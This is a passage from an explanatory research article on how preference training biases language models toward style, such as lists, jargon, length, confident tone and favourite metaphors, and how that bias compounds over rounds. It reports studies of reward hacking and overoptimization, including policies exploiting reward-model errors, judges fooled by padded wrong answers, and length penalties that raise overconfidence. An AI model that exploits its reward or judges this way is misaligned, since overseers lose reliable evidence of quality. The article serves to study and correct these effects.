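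The reward models' preference for jargon is more clearly a mistake. People slightly favoured answers with jargon in the training data but rejected jargon when it was the only difference between two answers. Experts use technical terms, so the answers with jargon were probably better for other reasons, and the reward models learned to reward the terms as well. Across all five features, having more of the feature correlated with winning at an average of +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people on the same rewritten pairs.

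*From Lists to Emojis* includes an experiment that comes close to proving that patterns in the data cause the matching patterns in the model, which the match alone doesn't prove. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took a set of comparisons, removed every example containing the format they were testing, added a few pairs in which the formatted version won, and trained a reward model on the result.

| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Reward model chose the list | Reward model chose bold type |
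|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88% |

The full set had about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is roughly 100 pairs at most. Those pairs were the reward model's only training data on lists. In an ordinary dataset with thousands of lists on both the winning and the losing side, 100 biased pairs would matter much less. The result applies best to rare features, such as a favourite metaphor, because few other comparisons can correct the bias.

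### Confident wording and missed errors

A preference for bold type is mostly harmless if raters still notice mistakes. Tone is more worrying because it can affect whether they notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in model answers and another rate their overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

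The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or with authority. These instructions might also change how many mistakes a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 of the examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

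Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, since good answers may simply sound more assured. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is more convincing, because crowdworkers' error counts moved in the wrong direction. Overall impressions can also distort these counts. When Hosking and colleagues showed an answer under the wrong question, crowdworkers marked it as less factual, even though its facts hadn't changed and they had been told to ignore the question.

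Model judges have a similar problem with length. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on 2,092 questions, each with a correct answer and an answer containing one planted error. GPT-4o then rewrote each pair in a more formal, authoritative style and, separately, made the wrong answer about twice as long while keeping its error. A judge got credit only if it chose the correct answer both before and after the change.

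| Judge | Correct before and after polishing | Correct before and after padding the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 82% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 62% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 51% |

To score 90% in the first test, GPT-4o must have been right on at least 90% of the plain pairs. Padding therefore turned a correct choice into a wrong one in at least 28% of all pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected, so this weakness isn't inevitable, but a developer who picks a cheap judge may get one that has it.

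Li and colleagues describe their style rewrites as changing both answers, which would give neither an advantage. The polishing result therefore shows that most judges cope with formal prose, but not whether they would still prefer the correct answer if only the wrong one were polished.

### When a preference for style is reasonable

Numbered steps help someone following a recipe or fixing a printer more than a dense paragraph does, so raters who choose the list may be right. Length can also be a sensible guide. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal questions, models that wrote longer answers were generally more accurate (rank correlation of about 0.7), so a rater with no time to check the law would do fairly well by choosing the longer answer.

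The extra words probably didn't make the answers accurate, though. Most of them were headings, background and undisputed legal points, and GPT-5.5 had the second-best accuracy with one of the shortest average answers. Length was a sign of a capable model, but it stops being a useful one once training rewards length directly, because any model can write more.

Testing whether a stylistic feature helps readers requires measuring how well they can use the answer, because preference votes only show that people like the feature. Researchers could ask one group to choose between a list and a paragraph containing the same facts, and randomly assign other readers to one version before having them answer questions about the content or carry out the instructions. If the first group preferred the list and the readers assigned to it did better, the preference would be justified. If they did no better,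 the preference would be a matter of taste, and training on it would produce more lists without making answers more useful.

Such a test also needs some wrong answers, because a format that makes readers accept both correct and incorrect answers more often makes the text more persuasive but leaves readers no better informed.

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) reports an experiment on answer length in which participants decided whether to agree with a language model's answer. When the answer was wrong, their estimated chance of rejecting it was 54% at medium length, 25% when it was short and 31% when it was long. The 95% intervals are wide, at 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones. Still, the result suggests that some extra explanation helps readers catch mistakes and that too much may make mistakes harder to catch. Preferring longer answers could then be right at first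 and become a mistake as answers grow. Lists need a similar test because they are the feature on which people and reward models agree most.

### Inconsistent ratings and the direction of bias

People sometimes rate the same thing differently on different occasions. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, a fifth of such pairs had scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one person scored two equivalent requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards at 100 and 0.

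Random inconsistency weakens a preference but can't give it a direction. Suppose that a rater chooses by coin flip in a fraction ε of comparisons and otherwise chooses the list with probability p. The overall chance of choosing the list is

$$P(\text{list wins}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

If p is 50%, random choices by a careless rater leave it at 50%. If p is 65.5% and a fifth of choices are random, the observed rate falls to 62.4%, and the bonus that a reward model learns falls from 0.64 to 0.51 points. Purely random choices therefore make a policy trained on these ratings change less.

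Luck can give a rare feature a temporary advantage. If raters choose at random in 100 pairs where only one response has the feature, that response wins 60 or more times about 3% of the time, and a reward model will learn the difference as if it were a real preference. But a new batch of comparisons is just as likely to favor responses without the feature, so luck doesn't explain a trend that continues over many rounds.

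Rater inconsistency can also be systematic. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people without a settled opinion often construct one from whatever stands out at the moment. If a heading or a confident tone tends to stand out, these raters will lean the same way, and their votes will add up.

PluriHarms found that inconsistent annotators leaned in one direction, although it studied ratings of harm and not style. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of this, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent and will also have a high average. The result does show that inconsistent ratings needn't cancel out, but nobody has yet shown that inconsistent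 raters favour lists or length more than other raters do.

### Repairing the data or the loss

One way to reduce the bias is to train reward models on examples that contradict it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. The new pairs teach the reward model that adding a feature such as jargon doesn't make a worse answer the better one. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature and fine-tuned the reward models on them. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

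| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would produce. The repair also made the reward models favor lists less, which was unhelpful because their preference for lists already matched people's.

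Another repair changes the DPO loss. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give each annotator k a bias θ_k toward a feature that the developer names in advance. The probability of a choice becomes

$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big)$$

where δ is 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Training estimates θ_k along with the policy. When the bias already explains why an answer won, the policy learns less from that pair. Suppose that θ is 0.8 for length. Before the policy has moved, a win by the longer answer has a weight of 0.31 and a win by the shorter one has a weight of 0.69, where ordinary DPO gives both 0.5. If longer answers win 69% of these pairs, the two pushes on length cancel exactly.

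The formula also shows why we can't tell from votes whether a shared preference is a bias. If we add a constant c to the reward of every answer with the feature and subtract c from every annotator's θ_k, all the probabilities stay the same. The votes therefore fit equally well whether lists are better or every annotator is biased toward them by the same amount. Ferrara and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by choice, and by default their method aims to keep the feature about as common as it was in the reference model.

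The first test of BA-DPO used a planted bias. Each answer ended with a signature, and simulated annotators tended to favour names associated with women and with Black people. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of the favoured kind of name from about 50% to between 96% and 99%. BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of that increase.

With real annotators, BA-DPO removed about half of the lengthening caused by ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO lengthened a small model's average answer from 289 tokens to 385, and BA-DPO brought it down to between 335 and 341. The same annotators favored Markdown formatting (bold type, headings and lists) about as much as longer answers, and each feature won roughly 73% of the pairs that differed in it. Yet DPO barely changed how often the model used Markdown, so a strong preference among raters doesn't always produce a comparable change in the writing.

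BA-DPO corrects only the features that the developer names, and suppressing one feature can strengthen another. Ferrara and colleagues tested R-DPO, an older method that penalises length. At its published strength, it shortened answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown from 58% to 70%. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a more serious side effect in *Reward Bias Substitution*. When they penalised length while training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, its answers became shorter, but it expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy unchanged.

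Testing a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers can miss a bias that has moved to another feature, because the trained policy writes different answers and may exploit that feature in them. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring correctness and several features in answers written after the repair. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed included enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved.

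## How can a small preference grow from round to round?

Repeated training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit by compounding it. In one round, the optimal policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β the penalty strength. If the new policy becomes the next reference model and the reward stays the same, the next round multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds from an original model π₀, this gives

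$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Training for k rounds at a given β would produce the same policy as a single round with β divided by k. For example, ten rounds with β at 0.1 would have the same result as one round at 0.01, although each of the ten seems like a small change on its own.

### A feature that doubles its odds

Suppose that 2% of the original model's answers contain a certain metaphor, and that the metaphor adds a bonus b to an answer's score, whatever else the answer contains. Each round then multiplies the odds that an answer contains the metaphor by exp(b/β). If β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.069 points doubles those odds each round.

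| Round | Share of answers with the metaphor, continued training | Share with a reset every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | 14% | 4% |
| 5 | 40% | 4% |
| 10 | 95% | 4% |

A reset stops this growth because every round then applies the same factor to the same starting point. But the habit can persist after a reset if the reward itself changes, or if developers reuse the model's outputs as training data, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

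A bonus of 0.069 points means that an answer with the metaphor beats an otherwise equal answer 51.7% of the time. A developer would need about 3,300 comparisons in which the metaphor was the only difference to tell that rate from an even split. A preference too weak for anyone to notice in the ratings could therefore put the metaphor in 40% of answers after five rounds.

A reference model that blends the original model with the latest policy limits the growth. If the blend gives the latest policy's log-probabilities a weight of ρ and the original's a weight of 1 − ρ, the metaphor's odds level off at exp(b/(β(1 − ρ))) times their original value. In the example, the metaphor levels off at 8% of answers when ρ is 0.5 and at 95% when ρ is 0.9.

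### What happens to typicality over many rounds

The same reasoning applies to raters' preference for familiar text, which sharpens a policy's distribution in a single round. Over several rounds, the result depends on what raters find familiar. If they like text that is typical of the original model, perhaps because it resembles what they have always read, the reward in every round is r_true + α log π₀, and after k rounds

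$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_0^{\,1+k\alpha/\beta}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r_{\text{true}}}{\beta}\right)$$

If they like text that is typical of the current model, the target moves with the policy. Each round raises the previous policy to the power 1 + α/β, and the powers multiply:

$$\pi_k \;\propto\; \pi_0^{\,(1+\alpha/\beta)^k}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}}{\alpha}\Big[(1+\alpha/\beta)^k-1\Big]\right)$$

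For a rater who seeks novelty, α is negative. The table applies both formulas to the three equally good jokes from the one-round example, which start with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The size of α is a fifth of β throughout.

| What the rater likes | Power after 5 rounds | Power after 10 rounds | Jokes after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text typical of the original model | 2.0 | 3.0 | 88.5%, 11.1%, 0.4% |
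| Text typical of the current model | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.6%, 1.4%, under 0.1% |
| Text unlike the original model's | 0 | −1.0 | 11%, 22%, 67% |
| Text unlike the current model's | 0.33 | 0.11 | 36%, 34%, 30% |

Both tastes for the typical favour the most common joke, and the moving target only speeds this up. The two kinds of novelty-seeking have different results. A rater who always wants something unlike the original model first evens out the jokes, by round five, and then makes the rarest one the most common, which would be full drift toward novelty. This drift could go much further with real text, because improbable texts vastly outnumber probable ones. Only r_true keeps the policy away from gibberish, and it provides little restraint if the judge gives nonsense high marks.

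When a rater prefers jokes unlike the current model's, the jokes move toward equal shares and gradually settle there. If this preference is stronger, with α between −β and −2β, the rare jokes become common and the common ones rare every round, but the swings shrink. If α is below −2β, the swings grow.

These formulas are theoretical and assume that training reaches the exact optimum in every round and that the raters' bias never changes. How fast the process runs depends on the values of α and β. Zhang and colleagues measured a bias in helpfulness ratings that corresponds to an α of only about 0.003 for a 200-token answer. With β at 0.1, the power after five rounds would be about 1.14 for a fixed target and 1.15 for a moving one. After fifty rounds, it would be 2.4 or 4.1. A developer who runs a few rounds with that penalty should see little drift from typicality bias alone.

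### How the choice of pairs changes the growth

The reward can change when the policy changes, because some training methods score an answer by comparing it with other answers. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses one such method, identity preference optimisation, which is related to DPO. In this method, an answer's reward is its average chance of being preferred to answers from whatever source supplies the comparison pairs.

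The source of the comparison answers affects how quickly a preference grows. For example, suppose two good answers have Bradley-Terry scores of 1 and 0, and many bad ones have scores of −5. The good answers beat the bad ones 99.8% and 99.3% of the time, so their rewards are almost equal. Against each other, the better one wins 73% of the time. With β at 0.1, one round of comparisons against bad answers multiplies the better answer's odds over the other by 1.04, while a round among good answers multiplies them by about 10.

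Once a policy stops writing bad answers, raters compare only good ones in the next round, so small differences among them count for more. Chen and colleagues proved that this happens when raters' preferences follow a consistent order and a few strong answers are much better than a long tail of weak ones. DPO is less sensitive in that its optimum depends on which pairs raters see only when their choices don't exactly fit the Bradley-Terry formula.

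Over many rounds, the outcome depends on β, on the blend weight ρ, and on the share λ of comparisons that come from the latest policy. If the reference model is always the latest policy and raters rank the answers consistently, the policy ends up giving the top-ranked answer every time. If the reference keeps some weight on the original model, the policy still gives other answers, but their combined probability approaches zero as λ/(β(1 − ρ)) increases.

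Inconsistent rankings have a different effect. Raters may prefer a warm answer to a brief one, a brief one to a detailed one, and a detailed one to a warm one. If each of these preferences holds with probability ½ + a, a policy that starts near an even mixture never settles when

$$\rho^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

Continued training, where ρ is 1, always meets this condition if any pairs come from the latest policy. The policy then keeps changing style without moving in one direction, so a developer who compared only two rounds could mistake a cycle for drift.

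Chen and colleagues checked the predictions on preferences built from the HelpSteer ratings, with four answers to each prompt. They ran the update rule for 3,000 rounds on 4,924 consistently ordered sets and 118 cyclic ones. Raising either ρ or λ/β made the policies more concentrated on the ordered sets and the swings larger on the cyclic ones. They calculated these results on small tables of probabilities, without using a language model. The cycles also came partly from the method, which picked a quality such as helpfulness or correctness at random for each pair. The experiment confirms the mathematics on realistic numbers but can't show how often real raters' preferences are circular.

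A developer can slow both effects by keeping some weight on a fixed reference model, strengthening the penalty, or mixing in pairs from older sources. If the choice of pairs is causing a trend, changing their source while keeping the same raters and penalty should change how fast the trend develops.

### Selecting high scores also selects errors

So far we have assumed that the reward matches the raters' taste exactly. A real reward model makes mistakes, and training favors answers that benefit from them. An answer can score highly because it is very good or because the reward model overrates it, so overrated answers are more common among the highest-scoring answers than among answers overall.

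Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the source of much later work on this effect, gave a simple version of the arithmetic. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true gain from choosing a high-scoring answer is only a fraction of the gain in score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

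When the error in a score has a quarter of the variance of true quality, 80% of an answer's score advantage reflects better quality, on average. For an answer that scores 2 points above the mean, that is 1.6 points of quality and 0.4 points of error. Under these assumptions, raising the score always brings some real improvement.

Their experiment showed something worse. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters, which allowed them to measure "true" quality as often as they liked. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimised policies against the small models, quality according to the large one rose, reached a peak and then fell, while the small models' scores kept going up. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the results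 well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - c\log d)$$

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. Gao and his co-authors attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve describes DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

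The 2022 paper also contains a prediction for repeated training. Suppose that a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. Adding up k copies of R(d/k) gives

$$R = d\,(a - c\log d + c\log k)$$

Fresh labels thus add c·d·log k to the final quality. They reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers (the c term) but not the ordinary error (the a term). The calculation assumes that both constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail when k becomes large, but didn't test it.

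Repeated training with fresh labels should therefore help correct reward-model errors, but it compounds raters' tastes. In this experiment, the large model's preferences defined quality. When people are the raters, fresh labels can correct a reward model that overestimates how much they like lists, but will confirm any real preference for them. A developer can distinguish the two cases by showing raters the new answers directly. If the reward model's score has risen but raters no longer prefer the answers, the reward model is at fault. If raters still choose the more extreme answer, the drift reflects their own tastes.

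Fresh labels may not keep up with the optimisation, however. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on what a given number of comparisons can buy:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the gain stops growing with K and further optimisation risks exploiting errors. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the rater and up to 300,000 comparisons, the relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

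If each of ten rounds adds 10,000 comparisons, log M rises only from 9.2 to 11.5, while the KL divergence from the original model rises at least tenfold if each round adds as much as the first. This calculation is too pessimistic for repeated training in one respect. The theorem applies to pairs chosen without knowing which answers were good, while later rounds draw their pairs from a policy that has already learned something about quality. Those comparisons should be more informative than the same number of random ones. A developer who keeps training without new comparisons doesn't get this advantage.

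### A bias that appears only in new answers

The same kind of error can occur with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on two sets of human comparisons. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens versus 76 in Anthropic's dialogue data and 38 versus 35 in a set of Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average.

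The DPO policy's implied reward, β log(π/π_ref), had little or no relationship with length on the answers in the comparison data, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward on the policy's own answers. A developer who looked for a length bias only in the original comparisons would have missed most of it.

Some of that relationship is arithmetic. The implied reward is a sum over tokens, and a policy's own tokens are on average more probable under the policy than under the reference model. Longer answers therefore get a higher implied reward even if the policy has no preference for length. The doubling in answer length is stronger evidence because this objection doesn't apply to it.

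Length grew early in training, which matters when training is repeated. In the dialogue experiment, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The policy's win rate against the preferred answers, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, and afterwards only length and the KL divergence kept rising. Park and colleagues think the policy learned to exploit length first and then failed to learn subtler features. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that models that are smaller or have a smaller KL budget rely more on simple features such as length on unfamiliar answers.

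Compounding multiplies a feature's odds by the same factor in every round. A bias from extrapolation should instead cause a jump in the first round, when the policy leaves the range of the data, and then weaken once raters have compared some of the new, longer answers. If growth continues at the same rate after several batches of fresh labels, extrapolation is a poor explanation.

Park and colleagues also tried penalizing length directly, using R-DPO from the previous section. In the dialogue experiment, R-DPO had a higher final win rate than ordinary DPO, and its answers were little more than half as long.

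### When the model's answers become alike

Later rounds compare the policy's own answers with each other, which makes the comparisons harder. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a ByteDance study, measured how similar the chosen and rejected answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.64 for answers by many different models in a public dataset and 0.86 for pairs written by a single 7-billion-parameter model.

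Training on the model's own answers still raised the usual measure, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, from 16.4% to 25.2% when the same small reward model chose the winners. The average answer also grew from 1,623 characters to 2,198. After a statistical correction for length, the win rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%, so most of the apparent improvement came with longer answers. Splitting the same amount of data into more rounds improved performance but made the length problem worse.

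Shen and colleagues suggest that the reward model is poor at ranking answers that are nearly the same, and that DPO changes the model too much when it is trained to separate two of them. Their experiments don't isolate this hypothesis. Similarity could also favour style for a simpler reason. Suppose that the quality of a model's answers varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that differences in length independently add variation with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Length then accounts for 4% of the variance in scores. If training reduces the standard deviation of quality to 0.3 points while the preference for length stays the same, length accounts for 31%.

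If this mechanism is at work, style will count for more in later rounds, and for less again when raters compare the model's answers with more varied ones. Under constant compounding, the influence of style would not depend on variety. Developers could also reduce that influence by discarding pairs that are nearly tied in quality.

The remedy in *AIPO* changes the DPO loss so that training puts more weight on pairs where the reference model already favoured the winner. Its strength is a positive number, written here as γ. Leaving aside an extra term that Shen and colleagues added for stability, the optimum of the changed loss is

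$$\pi^* \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\gamma}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta}\right)$$

This has the same form as the optimum under typicality bias. The change kept answers shorter at similar performance, but it did so by favouring text that was already probable under the reference model. If developers update the reference model every round, the exponents on its probabilities multiply. They could therefore curb the drift toward longer answers but introduce a drift toward typical text.

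### Majority tastes become universal

A policy can also become more one-sided than its raters even when the training process works as intended. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that standard preference training distorts preferences even with a perfect reward model. With two possible answers, the trained policy matches the raters' split only if β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

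Suppose a model recommends tea and coffee equally often, and 60% of raters prefer tea. With β at 1, one round of training raises the share of tea recommendations to 60%, matching the raters. If training continues from there with the same raters, the share rises to 69%, 77%, 84% and 88% over the next four rounds. It moves past the raters' 60% even though the reward model makes no errors. With the smaller values of β that developers often use, the policy overshoots in the first round, going from 50% tea to 98% when β is 0.1.

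Restarting each round from the original model avoids the compounding but preserves that model's leanings. If it recommended coffee 90% of the time, one round with β at 1 would leave coffee at 86%, and so would every later round that started from the original model. Continued training would bring the shares close to even by the fifth round and to the raters' own split at about the seventh, and would then keep shifting them toward all tea.

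Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, where minority tastes almost disappear. It should appear only where raters disagree, and it should favour the majority's choice. A reward-model error, by contrast, can favour something that hardly any rater likes. A developer can detect preference collapse by comparing how often raters choose a feature with how often the policy uses it.

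The remedy proposed by Xiao and his co-authors replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π, which gives an answer a higher reward when it is rare under the policy. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r), which matches the raters' split. It doesn't depend on the reference model, so repeating the round changes nothing. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the plain form of this method had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the usual penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of next tokens that are equally likely under a model, so a value in the thousands means near-random text. Xiao and his co-authors then applied the bonus only to answers that were plausible under the reference model. This reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 41% on the small model and by 29% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

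The failure of the plain version shows the risk of rewarding rarity. Raters who tire of a model and prefer text unlike its current output add the same kind of bonus to the reward. With α at −1, the policy settles at the same distribution, proportional to exp(r_true). Some weariness among raters could therefore protect minority tastes, as long as the raters still reject nonsense.

### Raters' tastes may change

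Raters who read a model's answers every day may come to regard its style as normal rather than grow tired of it. Their idea of typical text would then follow the current model, which is the case where the powers multiply.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied a similar loop between people's beliefs and a chatbot. In their mathematical model, a chatbot learns from N − 1 people and each of them learns from the chatbot, without realising that its opinion already includes their own. They count the same evidence twice, the chatbot learns from the inflated confidence, and the cycle repeats. If the chatbot gives each person's view a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the chatbot's view a weight of λ₂, the group becomes certain of a false answer when

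$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

In a group of 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Below it, the group reaches the truth. Preference training has a similar structure if raters learned part of their taste from earlier versions of the model, but developers treat their ratings as independent evidence about good writing.

For evidence from real use, the researchers examined WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. The trend in this variety turned downward at each of the three model version changes that they could study. When they followed the most active individual users, the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant on the main measure (p = 0.07). Over the whole year, variety fell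 among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5.

Qiu and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary, and it bears only indirectly on style. It comes from users' messages rather than ratings, and a shift in political topics doesn't show that anyone has come to like bullet points or a particular metaphor. The idea that exposure to a model changes raters' tastes is easy to test, because it predicts that raters will change their minds about old answers. A developer could ask raters to judge the same fixed set of pairs in every round. If their judgments move toward the current model's style, their tastes are shifting. Comparing regular raters with people who have seldom used the model would show whether exposure is responsible. The other mechanisms predict no change on the fixed pairs. Recruiting new raters would slow this kind of drift, but only while there are people whose tastes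 models haven't already influenced.

### Which excesses can raters see?

A preference stops compounding when raters no longer favour the feature, and they can only turn against an excess they notice. When raters give fresh labels, they compare two answers to one prompt, so they can see and penalise an answer that is absurdly long or full of emojis. Length and emoji use should therefore stop growing once they annoy people.

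Overuse of a metaphor is harder to catch when it appears only once per answer. A single mention of a goblin may be charming, and a rater comparing two answers can't see if the model also mentions goblins in 40% of its other answers. Raters who judge many answers from the same model may eventually get tired of the repetition, but a judge model that sees each pair separately can't detect it. Habits like this are therefore the most likely to grow unchecked.

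The number of useful comparisons also changes as a feature spreads. If a share m of answers has the feature, then in a fraction 2m(1 − m) of random pairs, exactly one answer has it. This is about 4% of pairs when m is 2%, half when m is 50%, and about 10% when m is 95%. As the feature becomes nearly universal, the comparisons provide less information about whether people want it. Adding answers from an older or different model would bring back pairs that differ in the feature.

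Even when raters turn against a feature, continued training removes it only gradually. If the metaphor has reached 40% of answers and its bonus becomes a penalty of the same size, its odds halve each round, so it takes five rounds to return to 2%. A reset with the new reward would bring it to 1% in one round.

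## How is drift measured across rounds?

To measure drift, researchers save a copy of the original model and another after each round of training. They give every copy the same prompts under the same sampling settings, since a higher sampling temperature makes any model's answers more varied and less probable, which could look like drift. Raters that took no part in training then score the answers. A model trained on one judge's preferences may keep getting higher scores from that judge after its answers have stopped improving. It also helps to score the answers from all rounds together, in random order, because a judge model may be updated or a person may grow tired between rounds.

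Wolf and colleagues came close to this design in their four-round experiments. They used preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round and tested the policies on 2,000 other instructions, every 300 steps of a 6,000-step run. However, the model that scored the answers had also supplied the preferences, so the scores measure how well the policy learned that model's preferences, which an outside rater might not share.

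One run isn't enough to establish drift, because chance can produce a convincing trend. Roe and colleagues repeated some of their imitation-training runs with new random seeds. None of the ten reruns reproduced the original rise in the superstitious "lucky" trait, and only five of ten reproduced the rise in sycophancy.

### Surface style

A program can measure most surface features, such as the number of words in an answer, the share of answers with a list, or the share of characters that are emojis. Roe and colleagues also tracked average sentence length, which collapsed in a DPO run where the judge's coherence score fell only slightly.

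*SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for models that improve themselves in cycles, combines several counts into one score:

$$\Delta = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_K}{K}, \qquad d_k = \min\left(1,\ \frac{|b_k - a_k|}{a_k + \epsilon}\right)$$

Here K is the number of features, a_k is the value of feature k in the baseline answer, b_k is its value now, and d_k is the relative change, capped at 1. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The score is convenient for raising an alarm, but it discards the direction of each change and caps its size, and a study of drift needs both. An answer that becomes 50% longer gets the same length score as one that becomes 50% shorter. Doubling the length and increasing it tenfold both give the maximum of 1. If the baseline has no emojis, adding one also gives the maximum. Reporting log(b_k/a_k) separately for each feature keeps the direction and size of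 the change, although features that start at zero need a small constant added to both counts.

The usual measure for word choice is the ratio of a word's frequency in the model's answers to its frequency in human text. The human text has to be of the same kind as the answers. For example, goblins are common in fantasy novels, so a comparison with novels could hide overuse of the word "goblin" in answers about programming.

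A list of known favourite words can also miss new ones. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied this problem with 44,782 stories by 20 models, which kept reusing names such as Elara and Elias. Their measure needs no list. If name i belongs to cᵢ of the N named characters, the probability that two characters picked at random share a name is

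$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the rest all have different names, SR is 3.8%. The researchers split SR into a part from known names, which made up at least 2% of a model's characters under ordinary prompting, and a part from all other names.

Banning each model's 20 most common names cut the known part from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the other part reached 1.4%, the highest of the eight strategies tested. Gemma, for example, began calling characters Hemlock. A developer who counted only the known names would have missed this. To track drift, a developer could fix the list of known names using the original model and then calculate both parts for every round.

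Official name registers provided a human baseline. In English, the ban reduced the share of characters with a registered first name from 52% to 20%, so the models had largely turned to invented names. Models can also overuse ordinary names. Leo was the most common name in both the French stories and the French register, but 16.6% of the characters had it, compared with 0.7% of the babies.

SR can be misleading when names are rare. Llama 3.3 70B used proper names in only 12% of its stories, so its baseline score was based on about 30 characters. SR could also fall because a model has started adding surnames, since the main analysis counted Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names.

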